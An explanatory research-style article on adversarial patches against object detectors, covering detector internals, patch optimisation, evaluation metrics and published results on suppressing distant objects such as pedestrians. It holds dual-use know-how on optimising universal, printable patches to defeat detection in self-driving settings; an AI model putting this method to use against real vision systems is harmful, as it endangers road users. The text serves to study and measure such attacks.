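# How adversarial patches affect the detection of other objects in a scene

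## How object detectors work and how a patch can affect distant objects

An adversarial patch is a small region of an image, with no restriction on its content, that someone has optimised to make a vision model fail. For example, someone might print a patch and paste it to a wall beside a road, a few metres from a pedestrian. A passing car's camera records both, and the patch covers no part of the pedestrian. The car's object detector, the program that should draw a box around every person and vehicle, might still draw no box around her until the patch is taken down.

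*Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection* (Saha, Subramanya and colleagues, 2019) describes this threat to self-driving cars, with the patch on a wall, a bumper or a hacked roadside billboard. *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (Lee and Kolter, 2019) suggests that one well-made sign on the sidewalk could remove pedestrians, other cars and street signs from the detector's output all at once, though neither group tested these scenarios on a road.

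Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) introduced the attack against image classifiers in *Adversarial Patch*. A classifier gives one label to a whole picture, and placing a sticker next to a banana changed the label from "banana" to "toaster". Their explanation was that a network trained to name one thing per picture learns to pick out the most salient item, so a patch works by being more salient than any real object. A detector does not have to choose one item, so they predicted that it would report a toaster where the patch is and that the rest of the image would be unaffected. Whether that prediction is reasonable depends on how a detector gets from pixels to boxes.

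### From an image to a list of boxes

A detector returns a list of objects, each with a box (a position, a width and a height), a class such as "person" or "car", and a confidence score. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) started the YOLO family of detectors, which produce the whole list in one run of one neural network.

Suppose the street picture measures 416 × 416 pixels and goes into YOLOv3 (Redmon and Farhadi, 2018). The network divides the picture into three grids of cells, and *YOLOv1 to YOLOv10* (2024), a review, gives their sizes as 13 × 13, 26 × 26 and 52 × 52. Each cell predicts three boxes, which makes 10,647 candidate boxes even if the street contains only one person. If the detector is trained to detect the 80 classes of COCO, a standard set of labelled photographs, each candidate consists of 85 numbers: four for the box, one for objectness and 80 for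 the classes.

The cells under the centre of the pedestrian's body are responsible for detecting her. If that centre lies at pixel (300, 220), it falls in the tenth column and seventh row of the coarsest grid, whose cells are 32 pixels wide. The network outputs a number t_x, maps it to a value between 0 and 1 with the logistic function σ, and adds the cell's offset c_x, so the horizontal centre of the box is b_x = σ(t_x) + c_x. The centre of a candidate box therefore cannot leave its cell. The network scales a preset width p_w to get the box's width, b_w = p_w · e^(t_w), and computes the height in the same way. A patch in the top left corner lies in different cells from the pedestrian's centre, and those cells produce separate candidate boxes.

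Objectness is the detector's score for whether a box contains any object at all, whatever its class. Training pushes it towards 1 for the preset box that best overlaps a labelled object and towards 0 over background, while the class scores get a training signal only where there is an object. At test time, as Saha and colleagues set out, the detector multiplies the two:

score = objectness × class probability

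Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pedestrian's candidate box has an objectness of 0.9 and a probability of 0.8 for "person". Its score is the product, 0.72. The detector then discards every box below the confidence threshold. Lee and Kolter give 0.5 as the default for real-time use of YOLOv3, which this box passes. If the class probability is halved to 0.4, the score drops to 0.36 and the detector discards the box, though it would keep it at a threshold of 0.1. Saha and colleagues evaluate at 0.005, where a box must lose nearly all of its score to be discarded. Whether a detector misses a person therefore depends on the threshold as well as on the patch, and a drop in either objectness or class probability can be enough.

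Several neighbouring candidate boxes usually fit the same pedestrian, and non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013) applies a greedy rule to each class separately. The rule keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every box that overlaps it by more than a set limit, and repeats with the next-highest-scoring box that remains. Overlap is measured as intersection over union, the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. A tight box on the wall and a tight box around the pedestrian share no area, so NMS cannot delete one because of the other.

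Brown and colleagues seem right up to this point. A typical classifier divides a total probability of 1 among its labels, so more probability for "toaster" leaves less for "banana". YOLOv3 instead computes each box's objectness score with a separate logistic function, so a high score on the wall does not arithmetically lower the pedestrian's score. If the patch removes her box, it must have changed the features from which the network computed her score.

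### How far a pixel's influence reaches

A patch can affect distant objects because the network processes the whole image in one pass and uses shared layers to make the predictions for all cells. In a convolutional network, each unit computes its value from a small window of the layer below, whose units have windows of their own. The part of the image that can influence a unit is its receptive field, and pixels outside it have no effect on that unit. As Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) explain in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, each added layer widens the field by a fixed amount, and each subsampling step, which lowers the resolution, multiplies its size.

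In the original YOLO, fully connected layers at the end of the network make every output depend on the entire image. Redmon and colleagues considered this a strength because surroundings help the detector tell an object from background. Their detector made less than half as many background errors as Fast R-CNN, a leading detector of the time that classified proposed regions. Later versions of YOLO are large enough that much the same is true of them. Saha and colleagues, who attacked YOLOv2, note that the final units of most fast detectors have receptive fields that span the whole image.

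The pixels in a unit's receptive field do not all affect its output equally, however. Luo and colleagues measured a pixel's influence as the derivative of the unit's output with respect to that pixel, and found that it falls off from the centre roughly as a Gaussian. In one network that they trained to segment street scenes, the theoretical receptive field was 505 pixels across, but the region with non-negligible influence was about 100 pixels across before training and almost 150 after it. This probably protects a pedestrian far from the patch less than the figures suggest. The derivative describes the effect of a small change to one pixel, whereas a patch changes thousands of pixels by large amounts, which the attacker has chosen for their effect. The patch's influence should still weaken with distance.

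The original R-CNN (Girshick et al.) largely lacked this path from a patch to distant objects. A separate algorithm proposed about 2,000 regions. The system then cut out each region with a margin of only 16 pixels, warped the crop to 227 × 227 pixels and ran the network on it alone. A patch outside a pedestrian's crop therefore had no effect on that crop's score, though it could still alter which regions the algorithm proposed. Running the network separately on each crop made R-CNN slow. Proposals and features took 13 seconds per image on a graphics processor, while YOLO processed 45 images per second.

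*Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) gave up the separation to gain speed. The detector runs its convolutional layers once over the full image. A small region proposal network then slides over the resulting feature map and scores nine preset boxes at each position for objectness, and a second stage classifies the proposals using features from the same map. This makes it a two-stage detector, whereas YOLO has one stage. Saha and colleagues overstate the reach of the original version when they list it among the detectors whose features come from all over the image. Ren and colleagues report a receptive field of 228 pixels for the proposal network with the larger of their two sets of convolutional layers. A window of that width around the pedestrian's centre starts at pixel column 186. A patch that ends at column 105 therefore cannot change the objectness of a proposal centred on the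 pedestrian, although deeper networks have wider windows.

Unlike YOLO, two-stage detectors pass only a limited number of proposals to a second stage, 300 per image in the main configuration of Faster R-CNN. If enough proposals on and around the patch score highly, they could in principle push the pedestrian's proposal off the list without changing its score.

Transformer detectors do not use the grid or the preset boxes. The best-known is DETR, which Carion, Massa and colleagues (2020) proposed in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers*. A convolutional network first reduces the picture to a coarse feature map, typically 1/32 of its height and width. Attention layers then update each position of the map with information from all the others. The last part of the model starts from a fixed number of learned vectors called object queries. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) says these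 encode how the sizes, locations and categories of objects are distributed over an image. Each query combines information from the map and the other queries to produce either one box with a class or "no object". Training matches every real object to exactly one query, so DETR needs no NMS.

In DETR, a patch anywhere in the image can affect any query directly, without its influence passing through a stack of windows. *Deformable DETR* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2020) instead restricts attention to a small set of sampling points around a reference position, partly because attention over the full map was slow to train.

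### Making a patch

The digital version of pasting paper on a wall needs an image x, a patch z, and a mask m that is 1 at the patch's pixels and 0 everywhere else. The patched image is

x' = x(1 − m) + zm

with the multiplication carried out pixel by pixel. Where m is 0 the original pixel stays, and where m is 1 the patch's pixel replaces it. Older adversarial examples change every pixel of an image by an amount too small to notice. A patch changes few pixels, and the only limit on z is the range of valid pixel values. In Saha and colleagues' experiments it is a square of 100 × 100 pixels near the top left corner of a 416 × 416 image, which is less than 6% of the area.

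To optimise the patch z, the attacker starts from, say, a black square, pastes it into the image, runs the detector and computes a loss, a number that gets lower as the output gets closer to the error the attacker wants. Backpropagation computes the gradients, which give the direction to change each pixel of z to reduce the loss. The attacker changes the pixels slightly in that direction, clips their values to the valid range, and repeats the process hundreds or thousands of times. The detector's weights stay fixed, but the attacker needs them to compute the gradients. This is the white-box setting, which *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) defines as complete knowledge of the attacked model. In a black-box test, the attacker tries the finished patch on a model that was not used to make it.

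A patch optimised on one picture only has to work in that picture. Whoever pastes paper on a wall does not know who will walk past, or where in the frame. That takes a universal patch: one z, optimised over many images and tested on images outside that set. The attacker runs through the training images and lets each of them adjust the same z, so that content which helps in only one scene tends to wash out. Lee and Kolter write the aim as

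maximise over z the average of J(h(A(z, x, t)), y)

where t is a random change of the patch's size, angle, position or brightness, A pastes the changed patch into the image x, h is the detector, y stands for the true boxes, and J is the loss that measures the detector's error on them. The average runs over images and over changes t. "Universal" describes the images and "white-box" the access to the model, and a patch can be both, as Lee and Kolter's is.

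The loss used to optimize a patch affects what the patch does. Lee and Kolter raise the detector's error on all true boxes. Saha and colleagues' main attack lowers only the class probability of one chosen category, at the grid cells where objects of that category are, and leaves objectness out of the loss.

### Salience, false detections and suppression

Most patch attacks on detectors put the patch on the object itself, and *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) describes them as placing an optimised patch on an object. The usual example is a person wearing a patch on a T-shirt. The patch covers part of the person and changes how they look, so a failure to detect them is not evidence that a patch can affect distant objects. For cars seen from above, *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) distinguishes "ON" patches,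 which lie on the roof, from "OFF" and "OFF-Side" patches, which lie in the area around the car. Only patches away from the object can show a contextual effect, meaning a change in the detection of an object that the patch does not overlap.

The patch on the wall may change the detector's behaviour in several ways. It may have high patch salience, which is the share of the detector's objectness, region proposals or attention, depending on the detector, that falls on the patch. It may produce a false detection on the patch, where the detector places a box although no real object is there. It may also cause suppression, the loss of a correct detection that the detector makes when the patch is absent. A pedestrian whom the detector misses with or without the patch does not count as suppressed. Suppression in this sense is different from non-maximum suppression (NMS).

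These effects can occur together or separately, as the product of objectness and class probability shows. If objectness on the wall is high but every class probability there is low, the patch is salient but no box passes the threshold. If the detector also assigns a confident "toaster", there is a false detection, and the pedestrian's box may remain, as Brown and colleagues predicted. Lee and Kolter often saw the detector find a patch made with DPatch, an earlier method, with high confidence and keep its other detections. The optimisation can also lower the pedestrian's class probability without producing a box on the wall, because Saha and colleagues' main loss does not reward a box on the patch.

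If an image contains a salient patch, a false box on the wall and a missed pedestrian, the patch did not necessarily draw the detector's response away from the pedestrian. In YOLO, the scores for the box and the pedestrian are separate outputs, and a single disturbance of the shared features could raise one and lower the other. Average precision, the usual measure of accuracy, does not show which happened, because false boxes and missed objects both lower it.

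## How to measure missed objects and false detections separately

Average precision (AP) is the area under a curve that an evaluator draws from a ranked list of boxes. For the class "person", the evaluator collects every "person" box that the detector returned on any test image and sorts them by confidence, highest first. A box counts as a true positive if its intersection over union (IoU) with a labelled person is at least 0.5 and no higher-ranked box has already matched that person. Any other box is a false positive. Going down the list, the evaluator updates two fractions after each box:

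precision = true positives so far / boxes so far

recall = true positives so far / all labelled persons

Suppose the test images contain four people and the list has four boxes, of which only the second is false. Going down the list, precision is 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, and recall is 1/4, 1/4, 2/4 and 3/4. Before measuring the area under the curve, most scoring programs remove the dips by replacing the precision at each recall with the highest precision at that recall or any higher one. The evaluation code of Detectron2, a library of object detectors, calls the result the precision envelope. It then multiplies each step in recall by the height of the envelope and adds up the products. In the example, each step is 1/4 wide and the heights are 1, 3/4, 3/4 and, for the person the detector never found, 0. AP is therefore 0.625, or 62.5%. The mean AP over all classes is mAP.

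Programs sample the envelope at different recall values. OD-Metrics' *map mar*, the documentation of a scoring package, lists 101 evenly spaced recall values for COCO and 11 for the early versions of PASCAL VOC, an older set of labelled photographs. PASCAL VOC later switched to using every point where recall changes.

### Different failures, similar scores

A hypothetical detector is tested on N images with one person in each. It finds every person and produces no false boxes, so its AP is 100%. The following cases use invented numbers, but the arithmetic is exact.

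Someone adds a patch, and the detector now places m false "person" boxes on it in every image, each with a higher confidence than any true box. It still finds every person. The list starts with mN false boxes, so precision after the k-th true box is k/(mN + k). That fraction grows with k, which makes the envelope flat at its final value:

AP = N/(mN + N) = 1/(1 + m)

One false box per image halves AP, and three reduce it to 25%, even though the detector has missed nobody. These figures depend on using the precision envelope. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula for AP without the envelope, and with one false box per image and many images, that version gives about 31% instead of 50%. AP also depends on the class and rank of the false boxes. False "toaster" boxes would leave the AP for persons at 100%, and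 so would false "person" boxes that rank below every true one.

Suppose a different patch makes the detector miss half of the people but produces no false boxes. Precision stays at 1 until recall reaches 0.5, and recall goes no higher, so AP is 50%. (Averaging over COCO's 101 recall values gives 51/101, or 50.5%, and averaging over the 11 values of early PASCAL VOC gives 6/11, or 54.5%.) A drop in AP from 100% to 50% could therefore mean that a car's detector finds every pedestrian but also falsely detects one on a wall, or that it misses half of the pedestrians.

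If a patch does both, the losses do not simply add up. With a recall of r and m false boxes per image ranked above all true ones, the envelope has a height of r/(r + m) as far as recall r, and

AP = r²/(r + m)

For r = 0.5 and m = 1, this is one sixth, or about 17%. Each effect alone lowers it by 50 percentage points, and the two together lower it by 83.

A patch can also do serious damage without changing AP. Suppose it lowers the confidence of every true box from 0.9 to 0.3 and adds no false boxes. The boxes stay in the same order, so AP is still 100%. But a car that discards boxes below 0.5 would miss every pedestrian, and its recall would drop from 100% to 0. This mismatch arises when the evaluator computes AP with a very low confidence threshold, such as the 0.005 that Saha and colleagues use. If the evaluator discarded boxes below 0.5 before computing AP, AP would fall to 0 as well.

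Raising the confidence threshold discards low-scoring boxes, some of which are correct, so it lowers AP even without an attack. Lee and Kolter measured a clean mAP of 55.4% for YOLOv3 at a threshold of 0.001, 50.3% at 0.1 and 40.9% at 0.5. With their patch, limited to valid pixel values, mAP fell to 13.8%, 10.4% and 7.2%. The absolute drop was larger at the lowest threshold than at the highest (41.6 points against 33.7), but the drop relative to the clean score was smaller (75% against 82%). Results from papers that use different thresholds are therefore hard to compare, even if they attack the same detector.

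One remedy is to report confidence directly. *ARMOR* (2026), a training method that defends detectors of cars in aerial images, reports the average confidence across all labelled objects alongside AP. That average would show the fall from 0.9 to 0.3, but not whether many objects lost a little confidence or a few lost all of it, so it cannot replace a count of missed objects.

In practice, too, a detector can have a low AP while missing few objects. *BadDet+* (2026) compares backdoor attacks, in which the attacker tampers with a detector's training so that it fails when a chosen trigger appears. One earlier attack, UBA, reduced the mAP of the FCOS detector to 4.89%, but its success rate at making objects disappear was only 28.65%. On another detector, DINO, the same attack reduced mAP to 0.19% and had a success rate of 97.88%. Backdoor attacks differ from patches placed in front of an untampered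 detector, but in both cases a low AP doesn't show how many objects were missed.

### Excluding boxes on the patch

Saha and colleagues wanted to know whether a patch makes the detector miss objects, so they removed false positives that overlap the patch before computing AP. They also kept only images in which no object of the attacked class overlaps the patch. The main text of their paper gives no minimum overlap for removing a false positive, so taken literally, the rule removes any that shares even one pixel with the patch.

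In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) attacked the transformer detector DETR. They ignored any box with more than 50% of its own area on the patch, and they applied the same rule to the labelled objects so that the clean and patched images had the same set of objects to find.

*Benchmarking and deeper analysis of adversarial patch attack on object detectors* (Labarbarie, Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues, 2022) reports AP both with and without the false positives on the patch. The gap shows how much of the drop in AP comes from those false positives. For the paper's version of Lee and Kolter's patch, AP for persons was 10.56% with the false positives counted and 74.36% with them excluded.

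Other works use IoU to decide whether a box is on the patch. *DisPatch* (2025), a defence, follows the rule of APRICOT, a benchmark whose test images each contain one adversarial patch, and requires an IoU of 0.1 between box and patch. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, require 0.5. The choice matters because IoU also depends on how much of the patch the box leaves uncovered. For a patch of 100 × 100 pixels, the rules sort four false boxes as follows:

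| False box | Any overlap (Saha and colleagues) | Over half of the box (Lovisotto and colleagues) | IoU of 0.1 (*DisPatch*) | IoU of 0.5 (Liang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 100, exactly on the patch | on | on | on | on |
| 40 × 40, inside the patch | on | on | on (0.16) | off |
| 300 × 300, containing the patch | on | off (11%) | on (0.11) | off |
| 100 × 100, just beside the patch | off | off | off | off |

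The 300 × 300 pixel box is the difficult case because eight ninths of it lie on the background and a driving system might treat it as a lorry. If any overlap with the patch is enough to exclude a box, this one drops out of the results and goes unreported. Under Lovisotto and colleagues' rule, it stays in the results and can lower the AP meant to measure missed objects. A false box just beside the patch lowers AP under both rules, even if the patch caused it and the detector still finds every real object.

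Depending on how an evaluation treats labelled objects, it can also count some misses caused by the patch covering part of an object. For example, a patch of 64 × 64 pixels, the largest that Lovisotto and colleagues use, would cover 41% of an object's 100 × 100 box if placed inside it, and the object would stay in the evaluation. If the detector then missed the object, the cause may be the covering rather than a contextual effect. Saha and colleagues avoid this problem for the class under attack by the way they select images.

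AP computed without the boxes on the patch measures suppression better than ordinary AP, but it still combines missed objects with false boxes elsewhere in the image. It also depends on how boxes rank by confidence rather than on whether they pass the threshold a real system would use.

### What an attack success rate counts

An attack success rate seems to avoid these problems because it counts failures directly, but the detector papers that report one define it in several different ways. For classifiers, the survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) defines it as the percentage of adversarial examples that the model misclassifies. For detectors, the survey lists the drop in mAP as a measure. Many detector papers still use mAP, including *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), which relies on it for its digital tests.

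Cao and colleagues give the common definition for objects:

ASR = 1 − true positives / labelled objects

The attack success rate, when measured as the fraction of real objects the detector misses, is one minus recall. A detector that misses 20% of pedestrians in clean photographs therefore has an attack success rate of 20% even without a patch. Some evaluators avoid this by treating the detector's output on the clean image as the correct answer.

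Cao and colleagues object that AP and ASR count some pedestrians as lost even though a car would probably still brake for them. A patch may shrink a pedestrian's box to the upper body, or break it into several fragments, none of which reaches an IoU of 0.5. They propose a "practical" success rate, which counts an attack on an image as successful only if at least one labelled person has no overlap with any predicted box. They designed it for patches on people, and it would suit distant patches less well. A neighbour's box in a crowd, or a large false box around a patch on the wall, could overlap a pedestrian whom the detector has missed, and the measure would then not count that pedestrian as missed.

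*DETOUR* (2026), a paper on backdoor attacks, defines a separate success rate for each goal. An attack meant to make one class disappear succeeds on an image if the detector finds no objects of that class. An attack meant to make everything disappear succeeds if the detector finds no labelled objects, and an attack meant to create objects succeeds if the detector produces at least one false box of the chosen class. If a picture shows ten pedestrians and the detector misses nine, with no box touching those nine, the attack's success rate is 90% when the evaluator counts objects. For the same image, the rate is 100% by Cao and colleagues' practical measure and 0% by *DETOUR*'s measure for the disappearance of a class.

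*DisPatch* counts an attack as successful if at least one box has a confidence over 0.3 and enough overlap with the patch, whether or not the detector misses other objects. The paper also calculates mAP with the patch as the correct object to find, so a lower mAP means a better defence instead of a worse one.

Liang and colleagues' success rate comes closest to the definition of suppression, although their patches are on the person. They first paste a plain grey patch of the same size in the same place, because that alone might cause a miss, and keep only the images in which the model still finds the person. The success rate is the share of these images in which the adversarial patch makes the model miss the person. They divide the misses into three kinds: no box at all, a box on the patch, and a box on neither the patch nor the person. For YOLO11s, a recent small version of YOLO, the success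 rate was 78.3%, which includes the 72.8% of images in which the model drew no box.

This division covers only images in which the detector no longer detects the person. If the detector keeps the correct box and adds a false one on the patch, Liang and colleagues don't count a failure. That is reasonable for testing whether the wearer escapes detection, but false boxes must be counted separately.

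Armory's *metrics package*, part of a software library for testing attacks and defences, provides such a count. With default limits of 0.5 for both IoU and confidence, it computes four quantities:

- the true positive rate, the share of labelled objects that the detector finds with the correct class
- the misclassification rate, the share that it finds with a wrong class
- the disappearance rate, which is 1 minus the other two rates
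- hallucinations, the number of boxes per image that do not reach the IoU limit with any labelled object

Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* report these rates alongside mAP for simulated street scenes. In one test on 20 images with colour and depth data, an adversarial patch reduced an undefended detector's mAP from 0.90 to 0.50. The true positive rate fell less, from 94% to 75%, while false boxes rose from 1.0 to 22.55 per image. The 40-point drop in mAP therefore overstates the increase in missed objects. Armory does not record how many of the false boxes were on the patch.

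*Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026), a study of patches in radar images, reports mAP along with the share of missed objects and the number of false boxes per image, neither of which can be worked out from mAP. Under its strongest attack, the detector missed 41.3% of objects and produced 1.021 false boxes per image.

### A protocol with paired images

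The following protocol combines these practices and is not a published standard. The evaluator runs the detector on three versions of each test image: clean, with a control patch, and with an adversarial patch of the same size in the same position. The detector's weights, input size, NMS setting and confidence threshold τ stay fixed.

The control patch is necessary because any square pasted into a photograph hides some background and adds edges. Saha and colleagues tried a white patch, a patch of random noise and an out-of-context patch, and none of them changed mAP by more than 0.3 points. A plain white or grey square controls for the hidden background. Noise also controls for strong texture, which adversarial patches usually have, so both are worth testing.

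Let U be the set of labelled objects whose boxes do not touch the patch area. For each object j in U, let D_v(j) be 1 if the detector finds j in version v of the image, and 0 if it does not. Finding j requires a box with a score of at least τ, the correct class and an IoU of at least 0.5, and each box can count for only one object. The letters c, k and a stand for the clean, control and adversarial versions. Recall of untouched objects is then

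R_v = (sum of D_v(j) over all j in U) / (number of objects in U)

The difference R_k − R_a is the net loss of recall. It can hide some suppression, because a patch may also help the detector find objects that it missed before. The suppression rate therefore follows individual objects:

S = (objects with D_c = 1, D_k = 1 and D_a = 0) / (objects with D_c = 1 and D_k = 1)

The denominator of the suppression rate is the number of objects the detector finds on both the clean and control images, an adaptation of Liang and colleagues' idea to objects away from the patch. Suppose there are 100 untouched pedestrians and the detector finds the same 80 on the clean and control images. With the adversarial patch, it misses 30 of those 80 and finds 5 of the other 20. Recall drops by 25 points, from 80% to 55%, but the suppression rate is 30/80, or 37.5%.

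Some of those 30 may have been borderline detections that almost any change to the picture would remove. To estimate how many, the evaluator can compute S again with noise in place of the adversarial patch, keeping the plain patch as the control. If noise removes 3% of the detections and the adversarial patch removes 37.5%, borderline cases account for little of the result.

A change in confidence can reveal an effect before any object is lost. Let s_v(j) be the highest score among boxes of the correct class that reach an IoU of 0.5 with object j, or 0 if there is none. The mean loss of confidence is

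ΔC = average of s_k(j) − s_a(j) over the objects with D_k = 1

To compute it, the evaluator needs the detector's boxes from before the threshold τ removes the weak ones.

Cao and colleagues' point about shrunken boxes also applies to distant objects. Some objects counted as lost may still have a badly placed box or a box with the wrong class. It helps to check that such a box does not belong to a neighbouring object or to the patch, and then to report these objects separately from those with no overlapping box.

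**Distance and class.** The evaluator can compute S separately for groups of objects. For distance, let d_j be the distance from the centre of the patch to the centre of the object's box, divided by the image diagonal. For each range of distances b,

S_b = (lost objects with d_j in b) / (objects with d_j in b, D_c = 1 and D_k = 1)

where "lost" means D_c = 1, D_k = 1 and D_a = 0, as before. A patch that always sits in the top left corner makes this hard to interpret. The objects near it are then also the objects near the top of the picture, which in street scenes are often small and far from the camera. If the evaluator repeats the test with the patch in several positions, distance from the patch no longer coincides with one part of the scene.

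Distance from the camera also matters for physical patches because it changes how large the patch appears. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) rebuild real scenes as three-dimensional models and report the viewpoints and distances at which a fixed patch works. Their patches are attached to the target object, but results for a patch on a wall could be grouped by viewpoint and distance in the same way.

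The same formula gives a figure for a single class when it includes only the objects of that class. *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors* (2025), which applies object detectors to pictures of radio signals, reports the share of missed detections for the attacked class and for all other classes together, at a fixed threshold of 0.4. An attack on one class should raise the share for that class and leave the share for the others low. If both rise, the patch has disturbed the detector more broadly.

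**False boxes on and off the patch.** For every box that has a score of at least τ and matches no labelled object, let p be the share of its own area that lies on the patch area. With N images,

F_on = (false boxes with p > 0.5) / N

F_part = (false boxes with 0 < p ≤ 0.5) / N

F_off = (false boxes with p = 0) / N

The middle quantity is for cases such as the box of 300 × 300 pixels, which would otherwise be left out of the results or counted with false boxes elsewhere. The evaluator also computes all three quantities on the clean and control images, using the same area even where there is no patch. The increase in false detections on the patch is F_on for the adversarial version minus F_on for the control version. A low threshold would inflate all these counts, because detectors produce many low-confidence boxes on ordinary background.

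If the controls change nothing, the protocol distinguishes the invented patches in the AP examples, which AP itself mixes up. The patch that adds one false box per image has S = 0 and F_on = 1. The patch that hides half of the people has S = 50% and no false boxes. The patch that lowers every confidence from 0.9 to 0.3 has ΔC = 0.6, and S = 100% at a confidence threshold of 0.5.

The evaluator should choose the score threshold τ before looking at the attacked images, preferably the value the detector uses in deployment. Liang and colleagues used 0.5 for detectors with a fixed list of classes and 0.3 for detectors that accept any class name as text, because these are the usual settings for each type. Repeating the measurement at a few other thresholds shows whether the result depends on many scores close to τ.

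The same patch and the same run of the detector affect every object in an image, so the results for those objects are not independent. Evaluators should therefore compute confidence intervals by resampling whole images rather than individual objects. With a test set as small as Armory's 20 images, these intervals are likely to be wide, especially when evaluators also split the objects by distance and class.

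## Digital experiments on objects that the patch does not touch

Between 2018 and 2020, three research groups designed patches to disrupt the detection of objects elsewhere in a picture, and all three reported large drops in mAP. In 2022, Labarbarie and colleagues ran the three methods on the same detector and computed average precision with and without the boxes on the patch. Excluding those boxes eliminated nearly all of the drop for one method but almost none of it for another. Much of this difference probably comes from what each method optimises.

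### Three attacks and their original scores

Brown and colleagues' toaster sticker does not work on detectors. *DPatch* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) reports that Faster R-CNN still found all the real objects in photographs with the sticker pasted in. The paper's own method replaces the true labels of each training picture with a single label, whose box is the patch and whose class the attacker chooses. It then optimises the patch to minimise the detector's usual training loss on that label, which is lowest if the detector finds only the patch. For an untargeted version, which has no chosen class, the paper gives a formula that maximises the loss on the true objects, but its description of the training still makes the patch the labelled object and sets the class number to 0.

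The test images came from PASCAL VOC 2007, which has 20 classes. An untargeted patch of 40 × 40 pixels in the top left corner reduced the mAP of Faster R-CNN from 75.10% to 2.90%. The paper reports that YOLO's mAP fell from 65.7% to 0, but the scores it lists for the 20 classes average 3.4%, the figure that Lee and Kolter also cite.

False boxes on the patch cannot explain all of this, because a false box only counts against the class that the detector gives it. One of the targeted patches, 20 × 20 pixels, was designed to be detected as a bicycle. With it, Faster R-CNN's AP for bicycles fell from 80.20% to 0.03%, as one would expect if false bicycle boxes ranked above correct ones. But AP also fell from 74.60% to 36.28% for sofas and from 74.80% to 25.66% for aeroplanes, which false bicycle boxes do not affect. The detector must have missed real sofas and aeroplanes, given them a wrong class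 or a badly placed box, or produced false boxes of those classes as well.

However, these results are weak evidence about patches that someone could print. Lee and Kolter point out that Liu and colleagues never clip the patch to the valid range of pixel values, so it can contain values that no camera would record. One result suggests that such values matter a lot. A patch optimised on Faster R-CNN reduced YOLO's mAP to 0.02%, whereas a targeted patch optimised on YOLO itself only reduced it to 1.85%. A patch usually works best on the detector it was made for, so my best guess is that extreme pixel values disrupt almost any network.

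Lee and Kolter keep the true labels and maximise the loss J on them. Each step moves every pixel of the patch z by the same amount α, whatever the size of its gradient:

z ← clip(z + α · sign(∇J))

They attacked YOLOv3 on COCO, ran 300,000 iterations and kept the best of five random starts. They also ran their own version of DPatch for comparison, and tested both methods with and without clipping:

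| Patch on YOLOv3 | mAP at threshold 0.001 | at 0.1 | at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 | 50.3 | 40.9 |
| DPatch, any pixel values | 9.21 | 7.23 | 4.88 |
| Lee and Kolter, any pixel values | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| DPatch, valid pixel values | 39.6 | 34.7 | 26.8 |
| Lee and Kolter, valid pixel values | 13.8 | 10.4 | 7.2 |

The two pairs of patches differ in other ways besides clipping. The unclipped patches measured 120 × 120 pixels and were always in the top left corner. The clipped ones measured between 80 and 120 pixels a side and appeared at random positions, with slight rotation and varying brightness.

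Lee and Kolter suspect that DPatch is weaker because its only labelled object ends up in a single grid cell. The candidate box responsible for that cell dominates the loss, so most of the loss disappears once the detector recognises the patch. If the detector also finds a pedestrian, her box counts as background. That adds a penalty for objectness but none for position or class, so removing her detection lowers the loss only slightly. With the true labels, every cell that a real object's box overlaps contributes to the loss. They did not test this explanation separately, but it fits their observation that the detector often found the DPatch and kept its other detections.

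However, a patch can raise their loss by causing false detections as well as missed objects. A detector's training loss penalises objectness over background, so confident boxes where there is no object increase it, and the patch's own area is an obvious place for such boxes.

The mAP figures do not show how much of the drop came from missed objects. Lee and Kolter counted boxes on the patch when they calculated mAP, and a randomly placed patch can cover real objects, which may matter a good deal. They describe the clipped DPatch as only marginally more effective than a random image, yet it lowered mAP by 15.8 points at the threshold of 0.001. If that description is accurate, pasting in any picture would cause a large part of that drop.

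False boxes on the patch also can't easily explain the whole drop. COCO has 80 classes, so false boxes of a single class can lower mAP by at most 1.25 points. The lowest class score at the threshold of 0.001 was 1.27%, for zebras. The patch had developed zebra stripes, so false zebras on the patch may well explain this score. But mAP fell by 41.6 points. To cause that drop alone, false boxes would have to reduce the scores of about 60 average classes to zero, which would require the detector to give one patch many different labels.

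Saha and colleagues chose an objective that avoids this ambiguity. They argue that an attacker can lower mAP with false boxes at the patch without using context, and that a missed pedestrian is more dangerous for a self-driving car than many false ones. Their main attack therefore lowers the class probability of real objects and gives no reward for false boxes. They tested two forms of it against YOLOv2 on PASCAL VOC. The per-image attack optimises a new patch for each picture for up to 250 iterations, stopping early once the detector finds no objects of the chosen class. The universal attack optimises one patch per class on half of the pictures and tests it on the other half.

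With boxes on the patch excluded from the score, the per-image attack lowered mAP from 76.04% to 55.42%. White, noise and out-of-context patches hardly changed mAP in the same test, so covering a corner of the picture or adding strong texture does not explain the drop. Universal patches, which were optimised without the test pictures, lowered mAP by almost the same amount, from 76.85% to 56.24%.

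The drop in AP varied widely between classes. AP fell from 79.25% to 29.66% for aeroplanes and from 87.59% to 42.07% for trains, but only from 75.41% to 65.20% for persons and from 77.39% to 77.12% for dining tables. The amount of training data does not explain these differences, since the patch for persons was trained on 643 pictures and the more effective patch for aeroplanes on only 68.

Larger universal patches also lowered mAP more. It was 76.47% with patches of 50 × 50 pixels, about 1.4% of the picture, and 72.25% with patches of 75 × 75 pixels. Liu and colleagues' 20 × 20 patches did far more damage, which is another sign of how much unlimited pixel values help an attacker.

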